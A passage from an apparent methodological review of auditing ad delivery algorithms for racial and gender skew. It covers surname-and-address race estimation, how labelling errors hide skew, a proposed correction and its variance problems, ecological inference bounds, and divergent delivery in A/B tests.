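The method also relies on Meta's regional breakdown, which now uses Comscore's market map instead of Nielsen's. Anyone repeating the 2024 study has to sort the voters into regions again, because some near a boundary may have changed region. Social Media Today reports that both maps divide the US into 210 areas based on local TV markets, so the method should still work.

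Auditors elsewhere can use whatever labels the platform supplies. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. Women and racial minorities were both underrepresented among the state's business owners, but they measured skew only by gender, using Google's labels of male, female and unknown. The ads went disproportionately to users labelled male. The labels are Google's guesses, and the "unknown" group may include more poor and non-binary people than the others. Advertisers can also buy demographic data from brokers, but Corpus and Koenecke cite tests in which brokers' labels were less accurate than a coin flip.

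A third option is to estimate race from other information. The most common method needs only names and addresses, which every state keeps for its voters.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) uses a person's surname and where they live to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Researchers often use it when they have names but no record of race. California's voter file doesn't include race, for example, so *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) uses an improved version of BISG to study voting in Los Angeles.

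The method starts with the racial makeup of people with a given surname, then adjusts it for the area. A technical appendix to *Validating the Applicability of Bayesian Inference with Surname and Geocoding* gives the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

P(r | s, g) = P(g | r) × P(r | s) / Σ [P(g | r′) × P(r′ | s)]

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in area g. The sum in the denominator covers all racial groups r′ and makes the probabilities add up to 100%. The formula assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated among people of the same race.

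Take an invented surname, Tarrow, and an invented area:

| Group | Share of Tarrows | Members living in the area, per 100,000 | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 35% | 10 | 3.5 | 72.5% |
| White | 60% | 2 | 1.2 | 24.9% |
| Other | 5% | 2.5 | 0.125 | 2.6% |

The products add up to 4.825, and 3.5 divided by 4.825 is 72.5%, so a Tarrow who lives in this area is probably Black, even though most Tarrows are white. This doesn't require the area to have a Black majority. In a country with 40 million Black and 200 million white people, these rates mean the area has 4,000 residents of each group. Because Black people are a much smaller share of the country, living in an area with equal numbers is evidence that a person is Black.

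If the rates were instead 1 per 100,000 for Black people, 3 for white people and 1 for others, someone with the same surname would have only a 16% chance of being Black.

### Turning probabilities into a list

If a voter has an estimated 72.5% probability of being Black, a researcher with individual-level data can give that voter a weight of 0.725 when counting Black voters. An auditor who buys ads has to upload the voter with the Black voters from one region, upload them with the white voters from the other, or leave them out. Meta later reports only regional totals, so she cannot match the probabilities to the people who saw the ad.

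The usual solution is to set a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, which Meta also uses in its own system, Tarrow goes on the Black list as if there were no doubt, and so does someone with a probability of 51%. A person who is 45% likely to be Black, 40% likely to be white and 15% likely to be another race goes on neither list.

In their paper on inferred attributes, Imana and colleagues tested this on a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters whose recorded race they could check. Of the people whom BISG labelled Black at the 50% threshold, about 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. The "white" label was more reliable, with 14% Black and 3% other. An auditor who uploaded 15,000 people with each label would expect this:

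| Label | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 labelled Black | 7,466 | 7,090 | 444 |
| 15,000 labelled white | 2,155 | 12,369 | 476 |

She would think that her audience was half Black, when it was actually 32% Black and 65% white.

Raising the threshold to 70% reduced the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%. That means at most 62% of the people labelled Black at this threshold were Black. If BISG's probabilities had been accurate for these voters, at least 70% would have been, so the method overestimated how likely they were to be Black. The error may differ in other places, and Imana and colleagues advise auditors to measure it for the population they study.

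A higher threshold also leaves fewer people to upload. It excludes Black voters whose surnames are common among white people, unless their addresses raise the estimated probability that they are Black enough to meet the threshold. The auditor therefore needs a larger pool of voters to fill the list, and the Black voters on it may differ from those she left out.

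## How labelling errors hide skew and what a correction can do

To compare how an algorithm treats Black and white people, an auditor might upload one list of people labelled Black and another of people labelled white. With the error rates that BISG produced in North Carolina, half of the people on the first list would be Black, as would one-seventh of those on the second. If the algorithm shows an ad to fewer Black people, it will still treat the two lists differently, but the difference will be much smaller than the one between the two races.

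Statisticians have corrections for this kind of error, but most need each viewer's estimated probabilities, and Meta reports only totals. In their paper on inferred attributes, Imana and colleagues calculate how much skew the wrong labels hide from an auditor who has only those totals, and propose a correction that works with them.

### A model of delivery with wrong labels

The size of the problem depends on how often the labels are wrong. Among people labelled as members of a group, the false discovery rate is the share who are not in it. Two error rates matter here:

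- p is the share of people labelled Black who are not Black. In North Carolina, with a 50% threshold, it was 0.503.
- q is the share of people labelled white who are Black. It was 0.144.

Another 3% of the people labelled white belonged to other racial groups. q excludes them because the model assumes the algorithm treats them the same way as white people.

The base delivery rate, R, is the share of the audience that sees an ad when the algorithm favours nobody. The skew parameter, S, describes how far delivery of the ad under test departs from that rate. Black people see the ad at the rate R × S and everyone else sees it at the rate R × (2 − S). If S is 1, there is no skew. If S is 0.9, Black people see the ad 10% less often than the base rate and everyone else sees it 10% more often.

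The second ad in the pair is neutral, so everyone sees it at rate R. Imana and colleagues give the example of a general music ad alongside one for hip-hop. They also assume that the algorithm responds to people's real race and not to the features that led BISG to label them.

If the labels are correct and the audience has equal numbers of Black and white people, the tested ad's audience is S/2 Black and the neutral ad's audience is half Black. The skew is therefore:

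D (true labels) = 1/2 − S/2 = (1 − S)/2

D is the neutral ad's share minus the tested ad's share, so it is positive when the tested ad reaches too few Black people. When S is 0.9, D is 0.05, or five percentage points.

### How much of the skew survives

Now suppose that BISG supplied the labels and that each list has h people on it. The tested ad reaches these numbers from the two lists:

Labelled Black: h × R × [S(1 − p) + (2 − S)p]

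Labelled white: h × R × [Sq + (2 − S)(1 − q)]

In the first line, the share 1 − p of the list is Black and sees the ad at the lower rate, while the share p is not Black and sees it at the higher rate. The second line applies the same split to the other list. The two lines add up to 2hR × [1 + (1 − S)(p − q)].

The neutral ad reaches h × R people from each list, so half its viewers carry the label "Black" however bad the labels are. Dividing the first line by the total and subtracting the result from one half gives:

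D (inferred labels) = D (true labels) × (1 − p − q) / (1 + (1 − S)(p − q))

Imana and colleagues do not print this formula, but it follows directly from the expressions in their proofs.

The 1 − p − q in the numerator is the difference between the two lists in their share of Black people, because the list labelled Black is 1 − p Black and the list labelled white is q Black. With perfect labels the difference is 1. In North Carolina it was 0.497 − 0.144 = 0.353. The denominator stays close to 1 unless the skew is very large, so the auditor would measure only about a third of the real skew.

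The paper's two theorems both follow from the formula. If the algorithm has no skew, D is zero with either kind of label, because the errors affect both ads equally. If it does have a skew, the inferred labels make that skew look smaller on average, under the paper's assumptions. Imana and colleagues had initially thought that labelling errors could also exaggerate skew. In a single test, chance can still push the measured skew above the real one.

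The formula also covers the case where p and q add up to more than 1, which the theorems do not address. The list labelled white then contains a larger share of Black people than the list labelled Black, and the measured skew points in the wrong direction. The sum was well below 1 for BISG in North Carolina, but an auditor who buys labels from a data broker should check it.

### A five-point skew that the test misses

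Take an audience of 30,000, half with each label, a base delivery rate of 6.5% and an S of 0.9. Imana and colleagues chose this delivery rate to match earlier audits with real ads. The expected results are:

| | True labels | BISG labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tested ad, labelled Black | 878 | 976 |
| Tested ad, labelled white | 1,073 | 1,044 |
| Neutral ad, each label | 975 | 975 |
| Share Black, tested ad | 45.0% | 48.3% |
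| Share Black, neutral ad | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Skew | 5.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Z | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Z is well above the one-sided threshold of 1.64 with true labels but well below it with BISG labels, so the auditor would report finding no significant skew. In the paper's own example, S is 0.87 and Z falls from 4.07 to 1.39.

The same shrinkage would have affected the 2024 audit of college ads if the researchers had used BISG labels with these error rates. They could have expected the seven-point gap between Strayer and Colorado State to shrink to about 2.4 points. With 1,500 viewers per ad, Z would have been about 1.3, so they would probably have missed the gap.

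More viewers would raise Z, which grows with the square root of their number. To get from 1.1 back to 3.1, the auditor needs about 8.5 times as many, or roughly 16,500 viewers per ad instead of 1,950. At the same delivery rate, she would need to upload about 255,000 people, and her ads would cost 8.5 times as much if the price per viewer stayed the same.

### Working back from the reported counts

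Imana and colleagues' correction uses information the auditor has beyond the two reported totals. She knows the size of her lists, and she can estimate p and q by running BISG on voters whose race is on record. Only R and S remain unknown, and she can find them from the tested ad's two counts.

Their solution is easier to follow if R × S and R × (2 − S) are treated as two separate delivery rates, one for Black people and one for everyone else. Write X for the number of viewers labelled Black and Y for the number labelled white. Then:

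Rate for Black people = [(1 − q)X − pY] / [h(1 − p − q)]

Rate for everyone else = [(1 − p)Y − qX] / [h(1 − p − q)]

In the example, X is 975.6 and Y is 1,044.4 before rounding. The first rate is (0.856 × 975.6 − 0.503 × 1,044.4) / (15,000 × 0.353), which is 5.85%. The second is 7.15%. R is the average of the two, 6.5%, and S is 5.85 / 6.5, or 0.9, so the auditor recovers both R and S without learning any viewer's race.

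She can then estimate how many viewers were mislabelled. The error rates among viewers differ from those on the lists, because the algorithm showed the ad to fewer of the Black people on each list. About 55% of the viewers labelled Black are not Black, compared with 50% of the list. About 12% of the viewers labelled white are Black, compared with 14% of the list. She moves these people to the right group and leaves out those of other races:

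| | Black viewers | White viewers | Share Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested ad, corrected | 562 | 1,391 | 28.8% |
| Neutral ad, corrected | 625 | 1,265 | 33.1% |

The shares are far below 50% because the lists contained about twice as many white people as Black people. The gap between the ads is now 4.3 points rather than five because the same S produces a slightly smaller gap in an audience that is one-third Black than in one that is half Black.

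Finally, the auditor puts the corrected counts into the usual Z-test. Z comes out at about 2.9, close to the 3.1 she would have got with true labels. In the paper's example, with S at 0.87, the correction raises Z from 1.39 to 3.73. Imana and colleagues also prove that the corrected counts equal those an auditor would calculate if she knew every viewer's race. The proof assumes that the labels are wrong at exactly the expected rates and that delivery follows the model exactly.

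### Simulations with North Carolina's error rates

Imana and colleagues simulated ads with many values of S to see how often the errors would matter. Simulation let them set the real skew, which nobody can do with live ads, and avoided the high cost of buying enough ads to cover all the combinations. For each value, they compared three versions of the test, one using true labels, one using BISG labels and one corrected for labelling errors.

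The table gives the values of S at which the test with true labels found the skew and the uncorrected test with BISG labels missed it:

| People in the audience | 50% threshold | 70% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.73–0.91 | 0.81–0.91 | 0.87–0.91 |
| 30,000 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.92–0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.90–0.97 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 150,000 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.97–0.99 |

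With an audience of 30,000 and a 50% threshold, labelling errors hide true skews of 2.5 to 7.5 points. With an audience of 10,000, they hide skews of 4.5 to 13.5 points. An audit can detect larger skews even with bad labels, but would miss smaller ones even with perfect labels.

Labelling errors could hide many real skews. The 75-point difference between lumber and cashier ads would still be detectable with any plausible labelling error, but most differences between ads for similar colleges or similar jobs are much smaller.

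A higher threshold narrows the gap because it makes the lists more different. At 70%, the lists' shares of Black people differed by at least 0.45, up from 0.35. In the five-point example, this would raise the uncorrected Z from 1.1 to about 1.4.

Imana and colleagues report that wherever the uncorrected test missed the skew in the ranges they examined, the corrected test found it. They conclude that the correction makes audits more sensitive and could extend them to places where voter files don't record race.

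### Why the corrected test overstates the evidence

The simulations assume that every count equals its expected value, but real counts vary by chance. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that their method omits variance and leave this to future work. Their equations are enough to calculate how variance affects the test, and the result undermines the claim that the correction detects skew that the ordinary test misses.

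Suppose neither ad is skewed. Each should reach about 975 people from each list, but chance typically moves each count by about 31. On one day, the first ad reaches 950 people labelled Black and 1,000 labelled white, while the second reaches 975 of each. The ordinary test gives a Z of 0.8, so the auditor correctly finds no skew.

If she applies the correction to the same counts, S for the first ad is 0.93. The corrected audiences are 29.9% and 33.1% Black, and Z is 2.1. She would report a significant skew in an algorithm that has none, because of 25 people more or fewer than expected on each list.

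This happens because the correction divides by 0.353, which enlarges the real skew, as intended, but also enlarges chance differences by the same factor. The Z-test then treats the corrected counts as if each viewer's race had been observed. It gives a standard error of about 1.5 points for the corrected gap, but the gap varies by about 4 points from one audit to the next.

In the five-point example, dividing the corrected gap of 4.3 points by the larger standard error of 4 points gives a Z of about 1.1, the same as before the correction. The correction gives the auditor no more evidence of skew, because it only rescales the counts that Meta reported, which are all she knows about the viewers.

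False alarms also become more common. A one-sided test at the 5% level should wrongly find skew in 5% of audits of a neutral algorithm. With these error rates, the corrected test would do so in about 27% if the auditor solves for each ad's delivery rates separately, and in about 19% if she assumes the second ad is neutral and uses the lists' error rates for it. A larger audience does not help, because it reduces the real variation and the calculated standard error in the same proportion.

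The uncorrected test does not have this problem. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies*, an epidemiology paper, notes that errors unrelated to the outcome can make a test less likely to find a real effect but are not expected to change its rate of false alarms. The first theorem implies the same for ads. In the five-point example, the uncorrected test would find the skew in about 28% of audits, compared with about 93% for a test with true labels. When the uncorrected test finds a skew, the auditor can trust the result as much as any other at the 5% level.

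Epidemiologists have long dealt with this because people often misreport what they ate or were exposed to. Gustafson and McCandless (2010) explain in *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* that if researchers know enough about the errors in a measurement, they can remove the bias but not the extra variability. The corrected estimate remains less certain than one from accurate data. Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi (2013) therefore estimate a variance for their corrected figure in *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, the step missing from the ad correction.

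An auditor can still use the correction to estimate how large a skew might be. In the five-point example, the ordinary 95% confidence interval for the measured skew runs from −1.4 to 4.8 points. Converting both ends with the formula gives a range of about −4 to 15 points for the true skew. The range includes zero, so she has not shown that the algorithm is skewed. But without the conversion, she might have told a regulator that any skew was below five points, when it could be as large as about 15.

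Correcting for labelling errors matters most when an audit finds no significant skew. A platform could cite that result, based on inferred race, as proof that its system is fair, but the corrected interval would show how little the result ruled out.

### Errors that follow the algorithm

The claim that labelling errors only shrink skew assumes that the algorithm responds to users' real race. Imana and colleagues support this assumption with Meta's disclosures about its system for balancing ad audiences. Meta uses BISG to measure the racial makeup of an ad's audience, but its delivery decisions draw on numerical summaries of each user's behaviour. They argue that because behaviour is related to race in many ways, the algorithm probably responds, in effect, more to users' real race than to their BISG labels. They describe this as partial support and leave other possibilities to future work.

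However, BISG's mistakes are not random. A Black person who lives in a mostly white area is more likely to be mislabelled than one who lives in a mostly Black area. An algorithm that uses location, or behaviour that varies by neighbourhood, may also treat these two people differently.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) examines this problem for a single set of outcomes, such as decisions on mortgage applications. When researchers assign race with a threshold, the errors can be correlated with the outcome, either because outcomes differ between areas or among people within an area. Depending on the correlation, the estimated racial disparity can be too small or too large. The paper's formulas don't apply to paired ads, but the same bias can occur there.

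The opposite extreme from Imana and colleagues' assumption is an algorithm that ignores race itself but shows the tested ad 10% less often to everyone with the kind of surname and address that BISG labels Black, and 10% more often to everyone else. About half the disfavoured group is not Black, and the favoured group includes some Black people. At the North Carolina error rates, Black people would see the ad about 5.5% less often than the base rate and white people about 2.7% more often. In a balanced audience, that is a skew of about two percentage points.

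The auditor with BISG labels would measure a skew of five points, which is already too high. The correction is based on the assumption that labelling errors have hidden most of the skew, so it would raise the estimate to about 16 points, nearly eight times the true figure.

Real algorithms probably lie somewhere between the two extremes, and an auditor with only aggregate data cannot tell where. Imana and colleagues cite earlier research on Uber users in which using inferred race both overestimated and underestimated racial disparities, though it could still help find their direction. This suggests that auditors can be more confident about the direction of a skew than about its size, whether or not they correct the estimate.

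### Where the error rates come from

The correction also needs accurate values of p and q. The auditor can measure them in North Carolina because its voter file records race, but there she could use the recorded race instead of BISG, as Imana and colleagues did when they tested Meta's balancing system with real ads. In a state without such records, she has to use error rates measured elsewhere, where surnames and neighbourhoods may predict race better or worse.

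Borrowed rates can change the estimate a good deal. If the measured skew is 1.7 points, the formula gives a true skew of 3.8 points when p is 0.4, 5 points when p is 0.503, and 7.1 points when p is 0.6.

*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) addresses a narrower problem, the sampling error in the census estimates that BISG relies on. It accounts for this error by repeating the analysis on many randomly varied versions of the data. In its simulations, uncertainty in BISG's inputs generally made little difference to the uncertainty of the final estimates, probably because BISG is a simple model based on a large sample. But an auditor still wouldn't know whether North Carolina's error rates apply in Ohio, and dividing by 0.353 would still add noise.

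Researchers can handle doubtful error rates by trying many values. Gustafson and McCandless describe a general version in which researchers repeatedly draw the unknown quantities from a range they consider plausible, redo the analysis each time and add the usual chance variation. The spread of the results then reflects uncertainty from both the unknown quantities and chance. Gustafson and McCandless prefer this to a written caveat because readers easily set caveats aside and remember the headline number.

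The auditor may have no error rates for attributes that the platform infers. Corpus and Koenecke point out that advertising platforms do not publish accuracy estimates for their demographic labels, and that outside tests disagree. Without those figures, she cannot calculate p or q for Google's gender labels, so she cannot say how much skew the labelling errors hide.

Corpus and Koenecke tested how much the users whom Google labelled "unknown" could change their estimate of gender skew. In one of their campaigns, 55% of the impressions shown to users with a gender label went to men. They simulated 1,000 possible gender splits of the unknown group under each of several assumptions. The estimate barely changed if the group was evenly split or resembled the labelled users, but the skew towards men grew if the group was 58% male, as a marketing company's figures suggested. The simulations varied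 only the gender of unlabelled users, so they do not account for errors in the labels Google assigned.

Imana and colleagues' model also handles only two groups at a time. An auditor who wants to compare Black, white, Hispanic and Asian viewers would need error rates for every pair of labels, and the model would need a separate skew for each group.

They have not yet tried the correction on real ads. North Carolina would be a good place to do it. An auditor could run the same pair of ads on lists built from recorded race and on lists built from BISG labels, then check whether the corrected skew from the BISG lists matched the skew measured on the recorded-race lists. Repeating this for several kinds of ad would also show whether the algorithm's ad delivery is related to BISG's labelling errors.

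## What aggregate statistics leave undetermined

The correction for labelling errors can turn two reported counts into two delivery rates because it assumes that all Black people in the audience are equally likely to see the ad, whichever list they are on. Without such an assumption, many different sets of facts about individuals fit the same totals, even if the platform adds no random noise and the audience is very large.

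Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available would leave only one possible value for it. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that racial disparities are generally not identifiable when the records of outcomes lack race and researchers have to predict it from other information. Researchers can still calculate the range of disparities that fit the data.

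### Two totals and the overlap between them

Suppose an ad reached 1,000 people, of whom 600 were women and 400 were over 55. The number of women over 55 could be anything from 0 to 400:

| | Fewest older women | Age and gender unrelated | Most older women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 55 | 0 | 240 | 400 |
| Women 55 or under | 600 | 360 | 200 |
| Men over 55 | 400 | 160 | 0 |
| Men 55 or under | 0 | 240 | 400 |

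Every column has 600 women and 400 people over 55. In general, if A of N people belong to one group and B to another, the overlap is at least A + B − N (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of A and B. With 900 women instead of 600, at least 300 of them would have to be over 55.

The table has four unknown numbers, and the report gives only three independent facts about them, so an advertiser would need one of the four numbers to calculate the others. Meta provides combined counts for age and gender but not for gender and region, so an advertiser can only calculate a range for the number of women in Ohio who saw her ad.

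The same arithmetic applies to rates. Suppose 40% of an area's residents saw an ad, and the auditor knows the area's racial makeup from the census. If 30% of residents are Black, the viewers could include all of them or none of them, so the rate among Black residents is anywhere from 0 to 100%. If 90% are Black, the range is much narrower. Even if everyone else saw the ad, they would make up only 10% of residents, so the other 30% must be Black viewers, and 30/90 is 33%. If nobody else saw it, the rate is 40/90, or 44%. With t for the share of residents who saw the ad and b for the share who are Black:

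(t − (1 − b)) / b ≤ rate among Black residents ≤ t / b

The rate also has to stay between 0 and 100%. The resulting limits are the Duncan–Davis bounds (1953). They require no assumptions about how people behave or how the algorithm works, but *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) notes that they are usually wide.

Even when one group's rate is confined to a narrow range, the possible disparity between groups can be wide. In the area that is 90% Black, the rate among the other residents could still be anything from 0 to 100%, so Black residents might see the ad anywhere from 67 percentage points less often than their neighbours to 44 points more often. Both groups could also have the same 40% rate. Equal rates are consistent with any single area's totals, so those totals alone can never prove unequal delivery within the area.

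Auditors avoid the problem by uploading only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others. Among the people on the list, b is then 100% or 0% in each region, so the two bounds are equal.

### The ecological fallacy

An auditor without such lists might compare areas instead. Take two areas with 1,000 residents each. In the first, 10% of residents are Black and 20% of residents saw the ad. In the second, 50% are Black and 40% saw it. The ad seems to favour Black people, but these could be the individual facts:

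| | First area | Second area | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black residents who saw it | 11 of 100 (11%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 161 of 600 (27%) |
| Other residents who saw it | 189 of 900 (21%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 439 of 1,400 (31%) |

Black residents saw the ad less often in each area and overall. Mistaking a pattern among areas for a pattern among people is called the ecological fallacy. The classic demonstration is a 1950 article by the sociologist W. S. Robinson. Using the 1930 US census, Robinson found that states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were less often literate than people born in the country. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where more of the other residents could read.

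To get a single answer from area totals, researchers have to add assumptions. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) describes two well-known methods. Goodman's ecological regression (1953) assumes in its simplest form that each group's rate is the same in every area. Applied to the two areas above, it gives a rate of 65% for Black residents and 15% for everyone else, but the true rates in the example are 27% and 31%. The Duncan–Davis bounds would not expose the error, because 65% lies within them. King's method (1997) lets the rates vary between areas and uses the bounds to rule out impossible values. It also assumes that the rates follow a certain statistical distribution, which the totals alone cannot confirm.

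Weaker assumptions give a range instead of a number. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) uses assumptions only about the direction of differences between groups within a neighbourhood and between members of the same group in different neighbourhoods. With no assumptions, the gap in the example (the Black rate minus the rate for others) could be from −43 to 76 points. If the auditor assumes that Black residents see the ad at least as often as their neighbours, and that people of either race see it at least as often in the second area as in the first, the range shrinks to between about 10 and 50 points. If she assumes instead that Black residents see it no more often than their neighbours, the gap is at most 10 points and may be negative. Whether she can report that the ad favoured Black people therefore depends on which assumption she makes, and she needs evidence for it from outside the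 totals.

### Corrections that need a row for each person

Researchers who study lending, voting and taxes also often lack data on race, but they usually have a record of each person's outcome. Most of their corrections for the missing race data depend on those individual records, so Imana and colleagues could not use them for ads.

The simplest is the weighted estimate in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, which counts each person as partly Black, according to their estimated probability:

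Rate for Black people = sum of the probabilities of those who saw the ad / sum of everyone's probabilities

An auditor can calculate the denominator from the list she uploaded, but she can't calculate the numerator without knowing which people on the list were viewers. If three people have probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, and the platform reports one viewer, the estimated rate is 60% if the viewer was the first person and 7% if it was the third.

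Even with individual records, weighting can produce large errors. It works if race makes no further difference to the outcome among people with the same surname and address, which is often untrue. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) tested methods on North Carolina's voter file in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*. The share registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters. The most popular existing method based on BISG gave an estimate of 24.1 points, and their own method gave 48.5.

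Their method, BIRDiE, compares people with different surnames in the same place. Suppose that 80% of the people with one surname are Black and 20% are white, and that the proportions are reversed for another surname. If 28% of the first group and 22% of the second saw an ad, the rates for Black and white people, x and y, must satisfy:

0.8x + 0.2y = 28%

0.2x + 0.8y = 22%

The solution is 30% for Black people and 20% for white people. The method assumes that a person's surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, location and any other recorded traits are known. This could fail for Asian Americans, for example, because a surname may indicate which country a family came from, and outcomes may differ by country of origin.

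The ad correction solves the same kind of equations, with two lists in place of two surnames. But two equations are just enough to solve for two unknowns, so no data is left to test the assumptions. McCartan and colleagues have thousands of surnames and can let the rates vary by place. To use their method, an auditor would need the number of viewers with each surname in each area. She could buy a separate ad for each surname, but then each ad would have its own auctions and budget.

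Kallus and colleagues avoid assumptions by calculating bounds like those of Duncan and Davis for each combination of traits, such as surname and ZIP code, and then averaging them. They need one dataset that links these traits to outcomes and another that links them to race. An ad auditor can get the race data from public sources, but the platform keeps the outcome data. The bounds are narrow only when the traits predict race or the outcome well. In a test on 14,903 mortgage applications, with county and income as the predictors, the ranges contained the true disparities but were wide, and all included zero.

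In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) show how much more individual records can reveal. They had about 148 million US tax returns for 2014, including 780,000 that the tax authority had audited, but no record of race. They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood, then calculated the disparity in two ways. One method weighted audit rates by that probability, and the other measured how steeply the audit rate rose with it. Under certain conditions, the true disparity lies between the two results. Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited, even though the selection process did not use race.

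The conditions are that Black taxpayers face more audits than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and that among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits. Elzayn and colleagues checked both by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records. They report that the assumption-free bounds of Kallus and colleagues would not even have shown which group faced more audits.

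If the researchers had predicted race from neighbourhood alone, they could have calculated both estimates from neighbourhood totals. But they would have lost the information that names provide, and they could not have checked the conditions without the matched records. A Meta advertiser gets totals for much larger regions, whose racial makeup varies less from one to another.

Individual records also help researchers measure an estimate's uncertainty. The "dual-bootstrap" in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* repeatedly recalculates the disparity using rows drawn at random, with replacement, from both the data used to predict race and the data on outcomes. In one simulation, the race model used 100 people and the outcome data covered 5,000. Resampling only the outcomes gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true disparity 54% of the time. Resampling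 both datasets raised this to 94%. An auditor who has only one total per list can't use this method because there are no outcome rows to resample.

### Reversals, repeat showings and harm to one person

The corrections above aim to recover a group's overall rate, but that rate can itself mislead. *Fairness Under Unawareness* gives an invented example of a lender that approves these shares of applicants:

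| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-income neighbourhood | 70% of 70 people | 80% of 30 people |
| Low-income neighbourhood | 20% of 30 people | 30% of 70 people |
| Overall | 55% of 100 people | 45% of 100 people |

Group B does better in both neighbourhoods and worse overall because most of its members live where approval is rare. Such a reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The overall gap matters for the question of who gets loans, and the gaps within neighbourhoods matter for whether the lender treats similar applicants alike. Someone who sees only the bottom row cannot tell that these two questions have opposite answers. An advertiser comparing women and men on Meta could miss the same kind of reversal within regions.

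Averages also hide how repeat showings are distributed. If 2,000 women account for 10,000 impressions, each saw the ad five times on average. They may all have seen it five times, or 1,900 may have seen it once while the other 100 saw it 81 times each. For a gambling ad, the second case would be much more worrying. Meta's breakdown by number of showings can help distinguish the two cases, but only for the advertiser's own ad. If 50 betting companies each show one ad to 1,000 people, their reports don't show whether 50,000 people saw one ad each or the same 1,000 people saw all 50.

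Totals also cannot establish that the algorithm harmed a particular person. Suppose it shows a job ad to 10% of women, and would have shown it to 10% of the same women if they had been men. Gender may have made no difference to anyone, or one tenth of the women may have missed the ad because of their gender while a different tenth saw it because of theirs. Individual records would show whether a given woman was online and whether she saw the ad. To find out whether she would have seen it as a man, someone would also have to change her gender in the input data, along with everything that follows from it, and rerun the algorithm.

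### Separating the message from the audience

Advertisers and academics often run A/B tests, which compare two versions of an ad to find out which message works better. The platform randomly divides users into two groups, each eligible to see only one version. But its delivery algorithm chooses which members of each group see the ad, and it may choose different kinds of people for each version. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, call this divergent delivery. Ali and colleagues measured the same pattern in their job ads. Divergent delivery is what an auditor is trying to measure, and counts of viewers are enough to detect it, but it is a source of error for someone comparing messages.

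Braun and Schwartz give the example of a landscaper who tests an ad about beautiful gardens against one about saving water. If more people click on the second, the message may be better, or the platform may have shown it to people who would have clicked on any ad for gardens. With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

| | Beauty ad | Water-saving ad |
|---|---|---|
| Nature lovers who clicked | 12 of 200 (6%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
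| Craft lovers who clicked | 16 of 800 (2%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| All viewers who clicked | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) | 42 of 1,000 (4.2%) |

The beauty ad does better with both kinds of people, but the landscaper sees only the last row and picks the other ad. Breakdowns by age and gender might not help, because the platform selects viewers using far more detailed information about their interests and behaviour. Braun and Schwartz doubt that platforms will offer tests that show both ads to the same mix of people, because they would lose some of the clicks that targeting brings in.

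Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 published studies that used these tests and found that most wrongly presented them as randomised experiments.

The main reply is *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025). Three of the five researchers are full-time Meta employees and a fourth works there part-time, which gave them access to individual records. They compared the audiences in 181,890 A/B tests on age, gender and other traits, including the 72 numbers Meta uses to summarise each user for ad ranking. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences' averages differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, which for gender is about ten percentage points.

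They argue that this is intentional and often useful. An advertiser who wants to know which ad will get more clicks on Meta should include the effect of targeting, because the campaign itself will also be targeted. The landscaper would be right to choose the water-saving ad for Facebook, as long as Meta keeps delivering the two ads as it did in the test, but wrong to conclude that water-saving is the better message for a billboard. Braun and Schwartz accept much of this. In a summary of their study from the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025), they object to presenting the results as if they came from balanced experiments, not to the tests themselves.

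Meta offers a different experiment, called a Lift test, for advertisers who want to know whether an ad works at all. It withholds the ad from a random group and compares everyone in that group with everyone who was eligible to see the ad, whether or not they saw it, so the algorithm's choices cannot unbalance the comparison. In 3,204 Lift tests, only 0.16% of the differences between the groups exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. A Lift test's result still applies only to the kind of audience that the algorithm chose.

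Burtch and colleagues also looked for settings that make A/B tests more balanced. They recommend asking Meta to reach as many people as possible, rather than to seek clicks or purchases, and giving both ads the same audience, budget, bids and schedule. Advertisers should choose where the ads appear and limit how often each person sees them, because otherwise Meta may show one version repeatedly to certain kinds of people. Only three tests in their sample met the strictest criteria. They found 17 more from the previous two years and added one with five ads and 1.8 million impressions. None of these sets of tests showed significant imbalance overall.

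This evidence is encouraging but limited. For the last test, the researchers analysed a 1% sample, or about 3,600 impressions per ad, so they could have missed a two-point difference in the share of women. In the 2021 audit of job ads, choosing Facebook's reach objective reduced the skew but did not remove it. Burtch and colleagues also warn that no settings guarantee balance.

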